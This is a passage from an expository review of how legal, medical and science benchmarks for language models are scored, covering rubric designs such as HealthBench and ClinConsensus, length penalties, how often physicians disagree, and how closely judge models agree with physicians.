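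LexRubric's results show the same pattern. When Chen and colleagues replaced the judge with each of three others, at least 98.7 percent of the pairs among 18 models stayed in the same order. The scores changed much more, with DeepSeek-R1 getting 59.5 percent from the original judge and 46.6 percent from Kimi K2.6. The experts' rankings matched the judge's somewhat less closely, with 90 percent of pairs among six models in the same order on average. The researchers' selection of questions may also have made the rankings more alike. When a question's criteria did not clearly separate larger Qwen models from smaller ones, they revised the criteria and removed the question if the revision did not help.

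The Brazilian team's next benchmark, *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), relies only on agreement between judge models. It uses 74 questions from exams for new judges, including 16 that require a full judgment, as in Poland. Four judge models ranked 23 models almost identically (Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings), but their average marks for the top model ranged from 6.45 to 7.43 out of 10. No human examiner marked any of the answers, and Pires and colleagues acknowledge that "agreement is not the same as correctness". The exams came with official marking guides, so examiners could mark some of the weaker judgments to test whether a detailed guide can prevent errors like GPT-4o's in Poland.

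## Medicine: from exam questions to criteria written by physicians

Medical benchmarks, like legal ones, started with exams. CMB, a Chinese benchmark that Wang, Chen and colleagues released in 2023, has two parts. The objective part consists of multiple-choice questions from the exams that Chinese doctors, nurses, pharmacists and medical students take, and a program checks the model's choices against the answer key. The subjective part consists of 74 clinical cases, each with several open questions, for instance about the diagnosis and treatment. GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and scores it from 1 to 5 on each of fluency, relevance, completeness and medical proficiency.

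The published scores are for models of GPT-4's generation and are now only of historical interest. The marking scheme has the same weakness as LLMEval-2's, because it awards points for style as well as substance. A fluent, relevant and fairly complete answer that recommends the wrong drug might get 5, 5, 4 and 2, an average of 4 out of 5. The scheme also doesn't specify how heavily GPT-4 should penalize a wrong drug when it marks an answer.

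### HealthBench: a separate list for every conversation

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, leaves the judge model much less to decide. It has 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a patient or health professional. Each ends with a message from the user, and the tested model writes the next reply. They cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Language models generated most of the conversations, but 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria for marking the replies. The median is 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026).

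Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A positive criterion describes something the reply should do, and a negative one describes a fault, so a reply loses points for meeting a negative criterion. The judge model, GPT-4.1, decides only whether the reply meets each criterion. OpenAI found that the model's verdicts matched physicians' verdicts about as well as physicians matched one another.

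Physicians wrote most of the criteria to apply to a single conversation. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a doctor asks about a patient with haemophilia who is bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure is falling despite treatment. A reply earns 10 points for telling the doctor to call for emergency help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never tells the doctor to call for help.

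HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations and describe general behaviour, such as putting an emergency referral early in the reply. The same criterion can be used for a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis whose oxygen is dropping and for one with a severe allergic reaction. Consensus criteria let researchers compare a model's behaviour across many situations, but they cannot test whether it knows the right dose of clotting factor. They are also much easier for current models. OpenAI's latest models score about 95 out of 100 on HealthBench Consensus, a subset marked only on these criteria, and below 60 on the full benchmark.

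### How one reply gets its score

The score for a reply is the total of all the points for criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive points available:

score = (positive points earned − penalties) / positive points available

The earlier example described a 58-year-old man with crushing chest pain from a heart attack. A model's plan for the next hour might include urgently reopening the artery and giving aspirin, but also include ibuprofen for the pain and leave out the warning about nitrates. Ibuprofen can make complications after a heart attack more likely.

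| Criterion | Value | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the blocked artery must be reopened urgently | +10 | yes | 10 |
| Warns that nitrates can make blood pressure collapse | +7 | no | 0 |
| Recommends aspirin | +5 | yes | 5 |
| Recommends ibuprofen for the pain | −8 | yes | −8 |

The reply gets 7 of the 22 positive points, or 32 percent.

This is compensating scoring, in which points gained on one criterion make up for points lost on another. A reply that recommended aspirin and warned about nitrates but left out the most important step, reopening the artery, would still get 12/22, or 55 percent.

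Physicians can prevent this by penalizing a reply for leaving something out as well as rewarding it for including it, as they did in the haemophilia example. The reply that Ravichandran and colleagues tested mentioned fluids but didn't tell the doctor to call for help, so it got 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, or −12 percent. An early instruction to call for help would have raised the score by 80 percentage points, to 17 out of 25, or 68 percent.

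A model's HealthBench score is its average score across all conversations. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official procedure, which keeps negative scores for individual replies and raises only a negative average to zero. Ravichandran and colleagues instead raise every negative score to zero before averaging. If a model scored 60 percent on one conversation and −40 percent on another, its average would be 10 percent by the official method and 30 percent by theirs. The gap is largest for models that often give harmful replies, so scores from the two methods shouldn't be compared.

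### ClinConsensus: no credit below ten criteria

ClinConsensus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, replaces the weights with a minimum. It has 2,500 cases in Chinese, and each has 30 yes-or-no criteria that all count equally. About 42 percent of the criteria appear in only one case, while others, such as using language that a patient can understand, recur across many. A reply that meets fewer than ten gets nothing, and each one from the tenth onwards adds the same amount:

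score = (criteria met − 9) / 21, or 0 if fewer than 10 are met

A response that meets ten criteria scores 4.8 percent, while meeting fifteen scores 28.6 percent and meeting thirty scores 100 percent. This scoring is meant to prevent a model from reaching a respectable average with scattered correct remarks.

Zheng and colleagues based the threshold on physicians' performance. They asked physicians to write replies to 285 cases and had other physicians mark the replies. The replies met an average of 10.19 of the 30 criteria, which the researchers rounded to 10. But the median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' replies would score zero. Other benchmarks have thresholds that their developers simply chose, such as the 7 points out of 10 needed to pass the research tasks in FrontierScience, OpenAI's benchmark for physics, chemistry and biology.

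The threshold doesn't make any particular criterion compulsory. A reply that met every criterion except one about calling an ambulance would get 20/21, or 95 percent. ClinConsensus also doesn't penalize dangerous advice. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious different errors are, and leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work. ClinConsensus prevents a thin reply from scoring well on a few good points, but a reply can still make up for a serious omission by meeting many minor criteria.

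The main result is also less informative than it looks. The eleven models met between 39.6 and 52.1 percent of the criteria, but their threshold scores were only 17.8 to 32.9 percent. Most of this gap comes from the formula, which subtracts nine criteria from every reply, though Zheng and colleagues take it as a sign that many replies collected isolated points without reaching the threshold. GPT-5.2, the best model, met 52.1 percent of the criteria, or 15.6 out of 30 on average. If all its replies had reached the threshold, it would have scored (15.6 − 9)/21, or about 32 percent, which is very close to the 32.9 percent it got. The eleven models are also in the same order by both measures.

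Individual cases provide better evidence that the threshold is useful. In 160 of the 2,500 cases, no model met ten criteria. One involved a cancer patient with suspected lung inflammation caused by immunotherapy. The models met 27.6 percent of the criteria on average, but they all left out the same specialist tests and the steps for managing the drug's side effects. Models also met 60.2 percent of general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8 percent of criteria about the specific case.

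### HealthBench Professional: points off for length

HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, was released in April 2026. It keeps the weighted criteria but changes the tasks and adds a rule about length. Its 525 tasks come from physicians' conversations with ChatGPT. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) lists 256 consultations about diagnosis or treatment, 142 tasks that involve writing documents such as clinical notes, and 78 research questions. One physician writes the conversation and the criteria, another reviews them, and a final review settles anything still unclear. About a third of the tasks come from physicians who were trying to make the model fail.

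The length rule is meant to offset the advantage that long replies have when they are graded against a list of criteria. A reply of 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words, keeps its score. A longer reply loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every additional 500 characters, and a shorter one gains points at the same rate. OpenAI now adjusts scores on the original HealthBench too, at 2.99 points per 500 characters.

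The length penalty is small enough that a useful addition can still raise the score. In the chest pain example, the missing warning about nitrates might take 250 characters. It would lose about 0.7 points on HealthBench Professional's scale and gain 7/22, or 32 points. A vague paragraph about healthy living would lose at least as much and probably gain nothing. However, a valuable sentence also lowers the score if no criterion covers it.

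Length greatly affects how OpenAI's models compare over time. The table combines scores from the *GPT-5.6* system card and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

| Model | HealthBench, unadjusted | Average length in characters | HealthBench, adjusted | HealthBench Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
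| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 64.7 |

GPT-5.1 scores highest on HealthBench without the adjustment, followed by GPT-5 and then GPT-6 Astra. With the adjustment, GPT-6 Astra is narrowly first and GPT-5.1 is last. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5 by more than 18 points. A reader who saw only the unadjusted HealthBench scores could conclude that OpenAI's models had got worse at medicine.

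### The same reply under three rules

If the chest pain reply were 3,000 characters long, it would lose 2.9 points for length on HealthBench Professional and score 29 percent instead of 32.

ClinConsensus requires 30 criteria. Suppose physicians added 26 about monitoring, further tests, follow-up and clear communication, and the reply met seven of them. The physicians would also have to rewrite the penalty for ibuprofen as a positive criterion, "avoids recommending ibuprofen", which the reply fails. Including the criteria about the artery and the aspirin, the reply meets nine of the 30 and scores zero.

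Two changes to the reply show how the rules differ. The first removes the ibuprofen. The second keeps it and adds 2,000 characters of general advice, which meet eleven more ClinConsensus criteria but none of the four HealthBench criteria.

| Version of the reply | HealthBench, unadjusted | ClinConsensus | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 0% (9 of 30 met) | 29% |
| Without the ibuprofen | 68% | 5% (10 of 30 met) | 65% |
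| With the ibuprofen and more general advice | 32% | 52% (20 of 30 met) | 23% |

Removing the dangerous advice more than doubles the score under either HealthBench rule. Under ClinConsensus, removing it barely changes the score, and the long version that still recommends ibuprofen scores highest.

Real models seldom gain so much from padding. Zheng and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between the length of a reply and its ClinConsensus score, and a modest one (0.21) after allowing for differences between models and cases. Only about 1 percent of the replies that reached the threshold did so without meeting any criterion specific to the case. But developers training a model to score well on such a list would have a reason to make its replies cover more points, and little reason to make it remove one harmful sentence.

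### What physicians' own answers scored

For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI gave each task to a physician in the relevant specialty, who had no time limit and could use the internet but not AI. The physicians averaged 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for health professionals. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, published by Becker's Physician Leadership, also lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8 and Grok 4.2 at 36.1, and notes that OpenAI was testing its own models on its own benchmark.

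| Type of task | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

Writing tasks make up 27 percent of the benchmark but account for more than half of ChatGPT for Clinicians' lead over physicians. GPT-5.4 by itself was barely ahead of physicians on these tasks, so most of the product's advantage on them comes from how OpenAI set it up. The product's lead on consultations is smaller, but GPT-5.4 by itself has that lead too.

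The choice of tasks probably favoured the physicians. OpenAI selected for conversations that were difficult for its own models, including them at about 3.5 times their natural rate. It did not select for difficulty to physicians. The choice of judge could have had the opposite effect, because GPT-5.4 marked all the replies, including its own.

On the original HealthBench, o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored physicians' replies in 2025. In ClinConsensus, physicians met only 34 percent of the criteria. When two groups of physicians marked eleven models' replies to 250 cases, they judged 51 and 54 percent of the criteria met. GPT-5.1, whose marking produced the published scores, judged only 37 percent met. The models' published scores are therefore lower than they would have been if physicians had marked the replies, as they did to set the threshold.

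These results show that models write more complete answers than physicians do, at least when judged against lists that physicians wrote. They are weaker evidence about who would treat a patient better. A cardiologist writing to a colleague may leave out aspirin because the colleague will obviously give it, or plan to decide about nitrates after examining the patient, and would get no credit on the list for either choice.

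### Current scores

GPT-6 Astra has the highest HealthBench Professional score in OpenAI's September 2026 system card, at 64.7. It scored 58.3 on the original HealthBench and 36.6 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI believes the original benchmark is nearing a noise ceiling, where the remaining differences between top models are due more to the marking than to ability.

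An outside group reached a similar conclusion in November. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical benchmarks, left out HealthBench because the scores of eight models, from GPT-6 Astra to the much weaker Grok 4.3, had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points. It kept HealthBench Professional and broke down the results for ten leading models. Their median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients, 48.8 for safety and ethics, and 47.0 for medical calculation. Scores for safety and ethics ranged from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra.

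The same results suggest that adjusting for length can change which of two strong models scores higher. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.6 on clinical decision-making, the largest category, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.5. But in a breakdown by type of criterion that didn't adjust for length, Claude scored slightly higher on medical accuracy and about ten points higher on both completeness and practical usefulness. Differences in how the two breakdowns weight the criteria may also contribute to the reversal.

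### What a list of criteria misses

A list of criteria covers only what its writers thought of. If the physicians hadn't foreseen that a model might recommend ibuprofen, the chest pain reply would have scored 68 percent instead of 32. Negative criteria work best for mistakes that models are already known to make, and a new model may make different ones. A grader who judged the reply as a whole might notice an unforeseen danger, although the Polish exam showed that a judge model can't be relied on to do so.

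A judge that scores each criterion separately can also miss how the parts of a reply fit together. A plan could recommend reopening the artery urgently in its first paragraph and waiting for blood test results in its last. A judge that looked only for the first recommendation would award 10 points. The physicians would need another criterion that covers the contradiction or the order of the steps.

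All three benchmarks grade a single reply. HealthBench includes criteria for asking about missing details, but the model never has to use the patient's answer. OpenMFM points out that HealthBench Professional also omits work in a hospital's electronic records, where a correct recommendation is useful only if someone enters the right order for the right patient.

### Physicians' judgment and clinical guidelines

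*GAPS* (2025), a competing benchmark, argues that HealthBench's physicians choose and weight the criteria without a transparent rationale, and that nothing formally links those choices to medical evidence. A reader can't tell whether a criterion reflects a guideline based on large trials or one physician's habit. *GAPS* instead generates its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, using GRADE, a common system for rating the strength of medical evidence.

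The invented criterion about nitrates is based on a warning that many doctors learn as a firm rule, but the evidence for the warning is much thinner than the evidence for aspirin. The nitrate criterion is nevertheless worth 7 points and the aspirin criterion 5, and readers can't tell why from the points alone.

There is a good case for keeping physicians' judgment, though, because guidelines barely address much of what HealthBench tests, such as whether a reply asks for a missing detail or explains a risk in words a frightened patient can follow. Someone still has to decide which guideline applies to a patient with three illnesses. Guidelines also differ between countries. One of the general criteria behind ClinConsensus is whether the model relies on Chinese guidelines first, then East Asian ones, and only then those from elsewhere.

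Clinical guidelines also don't determine how much weight each criterion should get. GRADE rates how certain the evidence is, which is different from how much an omission would harm a particular patient. Aspirin has strong evidence behind it, but leaving it out of the plan does no harm if the ambulance crew has already given it.

The objection is therefore stronger against undocumented criteria than against criteria written by physicians. Physicians could record the guideline behind each criterion, or state that it rests on their own judgment. Zheng and colleagues did something similar for one case, in which a 62-year-old man with high blood pressure woke with chest pain and sweating. They matched the criteria for this case to guideline recommendations, such as an urgent electrocardiogram and a blood test for heart damage. They present this as an illustration and have not validated all 75,000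 of their criteria this way.

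## How often physicians disagree about the same medical answer

HealthBench divides the marking of a reply into yes-or-no decisions, but physicians often disagree on them. To check its judge model, OpenAI had physicians independently mark the same replies against the same criteria and published their verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses these verdicts to look for the causes of disagreement.

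The data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one reply to one conversation, judged on one of HealthBench's 34 general consensus criteria. Physicians judged the criterion met 77 percent of the time, and they disagreed with each other on 22.5 percent of cases. Two people who answered "met" at random 77 percent of the time would disagree on about 35 percent of cases, so the physicians' agreement amounts to a Cohen's kappa of a little under 0.4.

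The split rate ranged from 19.2 percent for cases about hedging to 30.0 percent for cases about seeking missing information, and was 25.8 percent for emergency referrals. Physicians disagree at similar rates in ordinary practice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' readings had 75 percent concordance overall but only 48 percent for borderline abnormalities.

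### Physicians, criteria and cases

Variance decomposition measures how much of the variation in a set of results is associated with each of several factors. Here the results are verdicts of "met" or "not met", and the factors are the physician and the criterion. Knowing the physician would help predict a verdict if some physicians were much stricter than others, and knowing the criterion would help if some criteria were much harder to meet. The variation that neither factor predicts is called the residual.

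| Factor | Share of the variance in verdicts |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the verdict | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Residual, including the particular case | 81.8% |

Given the 2.4 percent figure, stricter training of graders would probably change little. Training can bring harsh and lenient graders closer together, but their steady differences are already small. By these figures, removing those differences entirely would lower the rate at which two physicians disagree from about 22 percent of cases to about 21 percent. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Training graders to use a shared rule for borderline replies might do more, but that can't be tested with these data.

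The 81.8 percent residual includes differences between replies that physicians agree on, because the calculation has no separate term for the individual reply. If one reply tells a patient to call an ambulance and another doesn't, two physicians may both say "met" for the first and "not met" for the second. The figure is therefore not the share of disagreement that comes from the case.

The split rate roughly separates disagreement over particular cases from differences between replies that the physicians agreed on. If two physicians differ on 22 percent of cases, disagreement accounts for about 61 percent of the total variance. Steady differences between physicians make up 2.4 percentage points of that, which leaves about 58 for disagreement over particular cases. Differences between replies that the physicians agreed on account for another 23 percent or so of the total.

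Borgohain and Mariathas avoided this problem in a second decomposition, which analysed whether physicians disagreed on a case instead of what they decided. The criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. This better supports their conclusion that disagreement depends mostly on the case.

### What predicts a split

Missing information was the clearest predictor of disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. The labels included missing information, such as a question about a child's fever that omits the child's age, and true medical uncertainty, such as a question about a treatment whose trials conflict, which no further detail from the patient would resolve.

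| Kind of conversation | Cases | Split verdicts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | (comparison group) |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians split on 28% of cases with missing information and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, so the odds of a split (split cases divided by unanimous ones) were about 2.55 times as high when information was missing. True medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Perhaps physicians can agree that the evidence is mixed and that a good reply should say so, but make different assumptions about a missing detail such as the patient's age.

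Borgohain and Mariathas therefore recommend closing the information gaps in test conversations. That would reduce disagreement only a little, because the labels explain about 3 percent of its variation. The odds ratio also matches the raw percentages, so it isn't adjusted for the criteria. Physicians probably judged conversations with missing details on different criteria from other conversations, such as whether the reply asked for those details. The criterion explains about as much of the disagreement as the labels do, so the two could be largely the same effect. A benchmark without any gaps would also no longer test whether a model asks the right questions.

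Physicians also disagreed most about middling replies and least about clearly good or bad ones. This finding is partly circular because Borgohain and Mariathas measured a reply's quality by the share of "met" votes it received, so a reply with one vote each way counts as both middling and a disagreement. When they excluded each case's own votes from the quality calculation, the relationship remained but explained only 3.0 percent of the variation.

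Other features predicted little:

- **Specialty.** The split rate was 20.8 percent in family medicine and 24.1 percent in emergency medicine. Of 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties, none was statistically significant. Physicians didn't seem to agree more within their own specialty either, but the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had marked.
- **Wording.** Criteria that called for a value judgment, as opposed to a check of fact, produced slightly more disagreement. Together with the length of the criterion and the reply, this explained 1.2 percent of the variation.
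- **Text.** A statistical model using simple features such as length ranked a split case above a unanimous one 58 percent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. One that used numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing.

### Divided opinion or one-off mistakes

In 94.1 percent of cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict. A split between them could mean that the profession is divided, or that one of the two misread the reply. Two invented extremes show how different the causes could be:

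1. Physicians are unanimous on 56 percent of cases and evenly divided on the other 44 percent. Nobody makes careless mistakes.
2. Every case has a verdict that all physicians would accept on reflection, but each physician gets it wrong 12.6 percent of the time, at random.

Two physicians would differ on 22 percent of cases at either extreme. With ten physicians per case, the extremes would be easy to tell apart, because the first would produce many nearly even splits, while the second would mostly produce one or two dissenters per case.

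Asking the same physician twice would also help, but no physician in the data judged a case more than once. Borgohain and Mariathas cite another study in which pathologists who reread borderline biopsies repeated their own earlier reading only 53 percent of the time. The two researchers think this kind of inconsistency could plausibly account for 20 to 40 percent of the residual, but they have no way to check.

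Adding more graders does not by itself produce high agreement. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked five models' answers to each of 200 flashcard questions, in which the model had to supply a missing word or phrase. The physicians could see the reference answer, which made the task nearly objective, but the kappa between pairs of physicians still averaged only 0.612. They had not discussed or calibrated their marking beforehand, so training might have helped more here than the HealthBench analysis suggests.

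### More specific criteria

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the HealthBench criteria that were each written for a single conversation. For *JHealthBench-L*, they adapted 79 of the conversations and about a thousand criteria to Japanese medicine, and two physicians then judged one model's reply to each conversation.

The two physicians agreed on 75.6 percent of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51. The percentage is slightly lower than for the consensus criteria, but the kappa is higher because replies met only about half of the criteria. Their scores for the same reply also differed widely, by an average of 0.235 on a scale where 1 is full marks. They were reviewing the criteria in the same session, so a panel marking with a finished list might agree more closely.

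Some of the original criteria had faults that medical expertise could not resolve. One read, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." In a conversation about postpartum depression, one criterion gave 7 points for suggesting that the patient split or skip a dose of her antidepressant, while another deducted 10 for recommending such a change without first consulting her psychiatrist. About a third of the 67 problems that the Japanese reviewers flagged came from the original benchmark.

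Physicians agreed much more closely in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). This Chinese benchmark includes questions based on real laboratory reports. Its physicians broke each expected response into criteria and linked every medical claim to a passage in a guideline or similar source. Three chief physicians (a senior rank in China) judged 1,296 criteria. When the researchers compared each physician with the others, macro-F1 averaged 0.904 and kappa 0.810.

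Physicians agreed more on whether a response had calculated a clinical value correctly (macro-F1 of 0.962) than on whether it had applied the right evidence to the patient (0.801). For criteria about applying evidence, individual physicians' kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69.

This could be consistent with the finding that the criterion explains little of the disagreement in HealthBench, because a variance decomposition can only compare the criteria in the data. If all 34 consensus criteria are about equally vague, vagueness could cause most of the disagreement and still explain almost none of the variation in disagreement between cases. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise the ceiling on agreement. Their data don't support so broad a conclusion. The Chinese study doesn't disprove it, though, because its cases and physicians also differed.

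### Judge models compared with physicians

OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1, HealthBench's judge model, agreed with physicians at a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples and got 0.707. Physicians agreed with one another at a macro-F1 of 0.681 on that sample.

| Study | Measure | Between physicians | Judge models |
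|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (OpenAI) | Macro-F1 | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on theme | 0.709 |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Macro-F1 | 0.681 | 0.707 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Macro-F1 | 0.756 | 0.795 to 0.851 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Macro-F1 | 0.904 | 0.930 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Kappa | 0.709 | 0.694 (best of nine) |

The judge models do at least as well as physicians in most rows, but the comparisons are not equally fair. In the Japanese study, the researchers compared the physicians with each other, but compared the judges with a final set of verdicts, in which a review group had settled the physicians' disagreements. The final verdicts are easier to match because they contain fewer mistakes. When compared with them, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any of the nine judges. However, this comparison favors the physicians, because their own verdicts helped determine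 the final ones.

The same researchers also tested judge models in English on 52 conversations from OpenAI's physician-graded data. The judges scored between 0.667 and 0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728 when compared with one another.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in software engineering, using people's ratings of how well short messages explained changes to a program. On the messages that raters disputed most, GPT-4's agreement with their median rating was 0.63 by Krippendorff's alpha, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. Comparing each rater with the median of the others raised the human figure to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was no longer statistically significant. In a similar test on disputed summaries of code, a human rater put in the model's place appeared to beat the other humans by about as much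 as the model had.

The Chinese medical study comes close to the fair comparison that He and colleagues recommend. It compared the judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, with the majority verdict of three physicians. It also compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth decided wherever those two disagreed, which is equivalent to a majority of three. The judge's lead of 0.026 is larger than the margin of error on either figure (about 0.015), so the judge did at least as well as a typical chief physician. However, all the responses came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the researchers checked the judge only on the questions based on laboratory reports.

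The replication by Agnoli and colleagues reused OpenAI's gradings, so it confirms that the original figure is reproducible, but not that it would hold with other physicians or other kinds of text. They then used GPT-4.1 to grade Google's AI-written search summaries on 41,180 HealthBench criteria, and the summaries earned 38.2 percent of the available points. The check on the consensus criteria offers little assurance about the many criteria written for single conversations.

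### What matching physicians proves

A judge model may be able to agree with physicians more often than they agree with one another. *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.89 between two physicians and calls it the "theoretical upper bound" for its task, but whether agreement between physicians is an upper bound depends on why they disagree. In one hypothetical extreme, physicians are truly divided on 44 percent of cases, and no judge could agree with a randomly chosen physician more than 78 percent of the time. In the other, physicians only make random mistakes. They still agree with one another 78 percent of the time, but a perfect judge would agree with each of them 87 percent of the time. HealthBench's data are not enough to determine which extreme is closer to the truth.

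If opinion is truly divided, a single correct verdict may not exist. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) makes this point about ratings in general and argues that the way researchers ask for ratings can distort the validation of a judge model. A physician who has to choose "met" or "not met" cannot record that either would be reasonable. Philipp and colleagues let their graders abstain when they lacked the expertise to decide, and physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult. Seven of the nine judge models abstained on at most 0.51 percent of answers.

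A judge model that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with one another could replace one of them without lowering average agreement. But when that agreement is modest, the judge can still have a large bias. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five judge models with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench verdicts. The table uses only cases where the physicians agreed.

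| Judge | Agreement with physicians | Agreement where physicians said "met" | Agreement where physicians said "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72% | 70% | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 81% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82% | 84% | 68% |
| Nemotron-253B | 87% | 93% | 55% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 89% | 96% | 45% |
| Always says "met" | 85% | 100% | 0% |

If any two physicians differ on 22 percent of cases, then when two agree, a third should agree with them about 86 percent of the time. Whenever three yes-or-no verdicts are not unanimous, two of the three pairs differ, so three physicians would be unanimous on 67 percent of cases. That is 86 percent of the 78 percent on which the first two agree. A program that always said "met" would agree with the two physicians almost as often as the third would.

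gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 have almost the same average across the last two columns, about 76 percent. But across all cases, gpt-oss-120b returned "met" 3.8 percentage points less often than physicians did, and GPT-5 returned it nearly 19 points less often. Using GPT-5 as the judge would substantially lower most models' scores. GPT-5's additional "not met" verdicts might be wrong, or they might reflect omissions that physicians overlooked. Agreement with physicians can't distinguish these possibilities, because it counts any verdict that differs from theirs as an error.

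A judge model's agreement with physicians on one medical task also does not reliably predict its agreement on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judge models with physicians on five tasks, and every model fell short of physicians' agreement with one another on at least one task. On a set of diagnostic cases marked out of 19 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same mark as physicians 68 percent of the time, about as often as another physician did. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 matched physicians' marks only 28 to 30 percent of the time. Claude was the harshest of these three judges on one task and the most lenient on another, so a single correction for strictness would not have fixed its marks.

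Buckley and colleagues trained a fairly small open-weight model to judge answers, using between 2 and 46 physician-marked cases per task. Its agreement with physicians on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 82 to 92 percent, the same as physicians' agreement with one another. This rise would be impossible if the physicians' marks differed from the untrained model's only at random, so the model must have learned some of the physicians' consistent habits. Those habits can include mistakes. When the trained model gave a borderline diagnosis a high mark, the researchers suggested it might have learned the physicians' leniency.

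## Short answers and research problems in physics: FrontierScience

Physicians often disagree about whether a reply to a patient is good enough. Physics answers should be easier to mark, because many are equations that a competent marker can check. FrontierScience, an OpenAI benchmark covering physics, chemistry and biology, has both objective and subjective questions. In its Olympiad track, the answer is a number, an expression or a short phrase. Its Research track has open problems like those that come up in a research project, and a judge model marks the answers with a 10-point rubric.

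In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 42 former international olympiad medallists and national team coaches wrote the Olympiad questions. Another 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote the Research problems, which should take at least three to five hours each. At least one other expert reviewed every Olympiad question, and at least two reviewed every Research problem, because their rubrics are harder to get right than short answers. If the writer and reviewer couldn't agree, the team dropped the question. OpenAI published 100 Olympiad questions and 60 Research problems out of more than 700 questions, and keeps the rest private to help detect whether models have learned the published ones from their training data.

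The Research problems are split equally between the three subjects. The Olympiad questions are mostly physics and chemistry, because it is easier to write questions in those subjects that end in a number or an expression. Biology answers are usually phrases. One sample question asks what mainly drives a change in how cells process a gene's RNA, and the reference answer is "RNA polymerase elongation rate". A student might write "how fast the enzyme copies the gene", and the marker would have to recognise this as equivalent. The overall Olympiad score therefore reflects physics and chemistry more than biology.

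### Dropping the questions that models solved

The writers tested their drafts on OpenAI's internal models. If a model answered an Olympiad question correctly, the writer had to change the question. If a model scored well on a Research problem, the writer discarded the problem or changed it substantially. Wang and colleagues expect this selection to make the benchmark harder for OpenAI's models than for other companies' models. Because of this selection, a score of 25 percent also doesn't imply that a model can solve a quarter of the problems a physicist typically meets.

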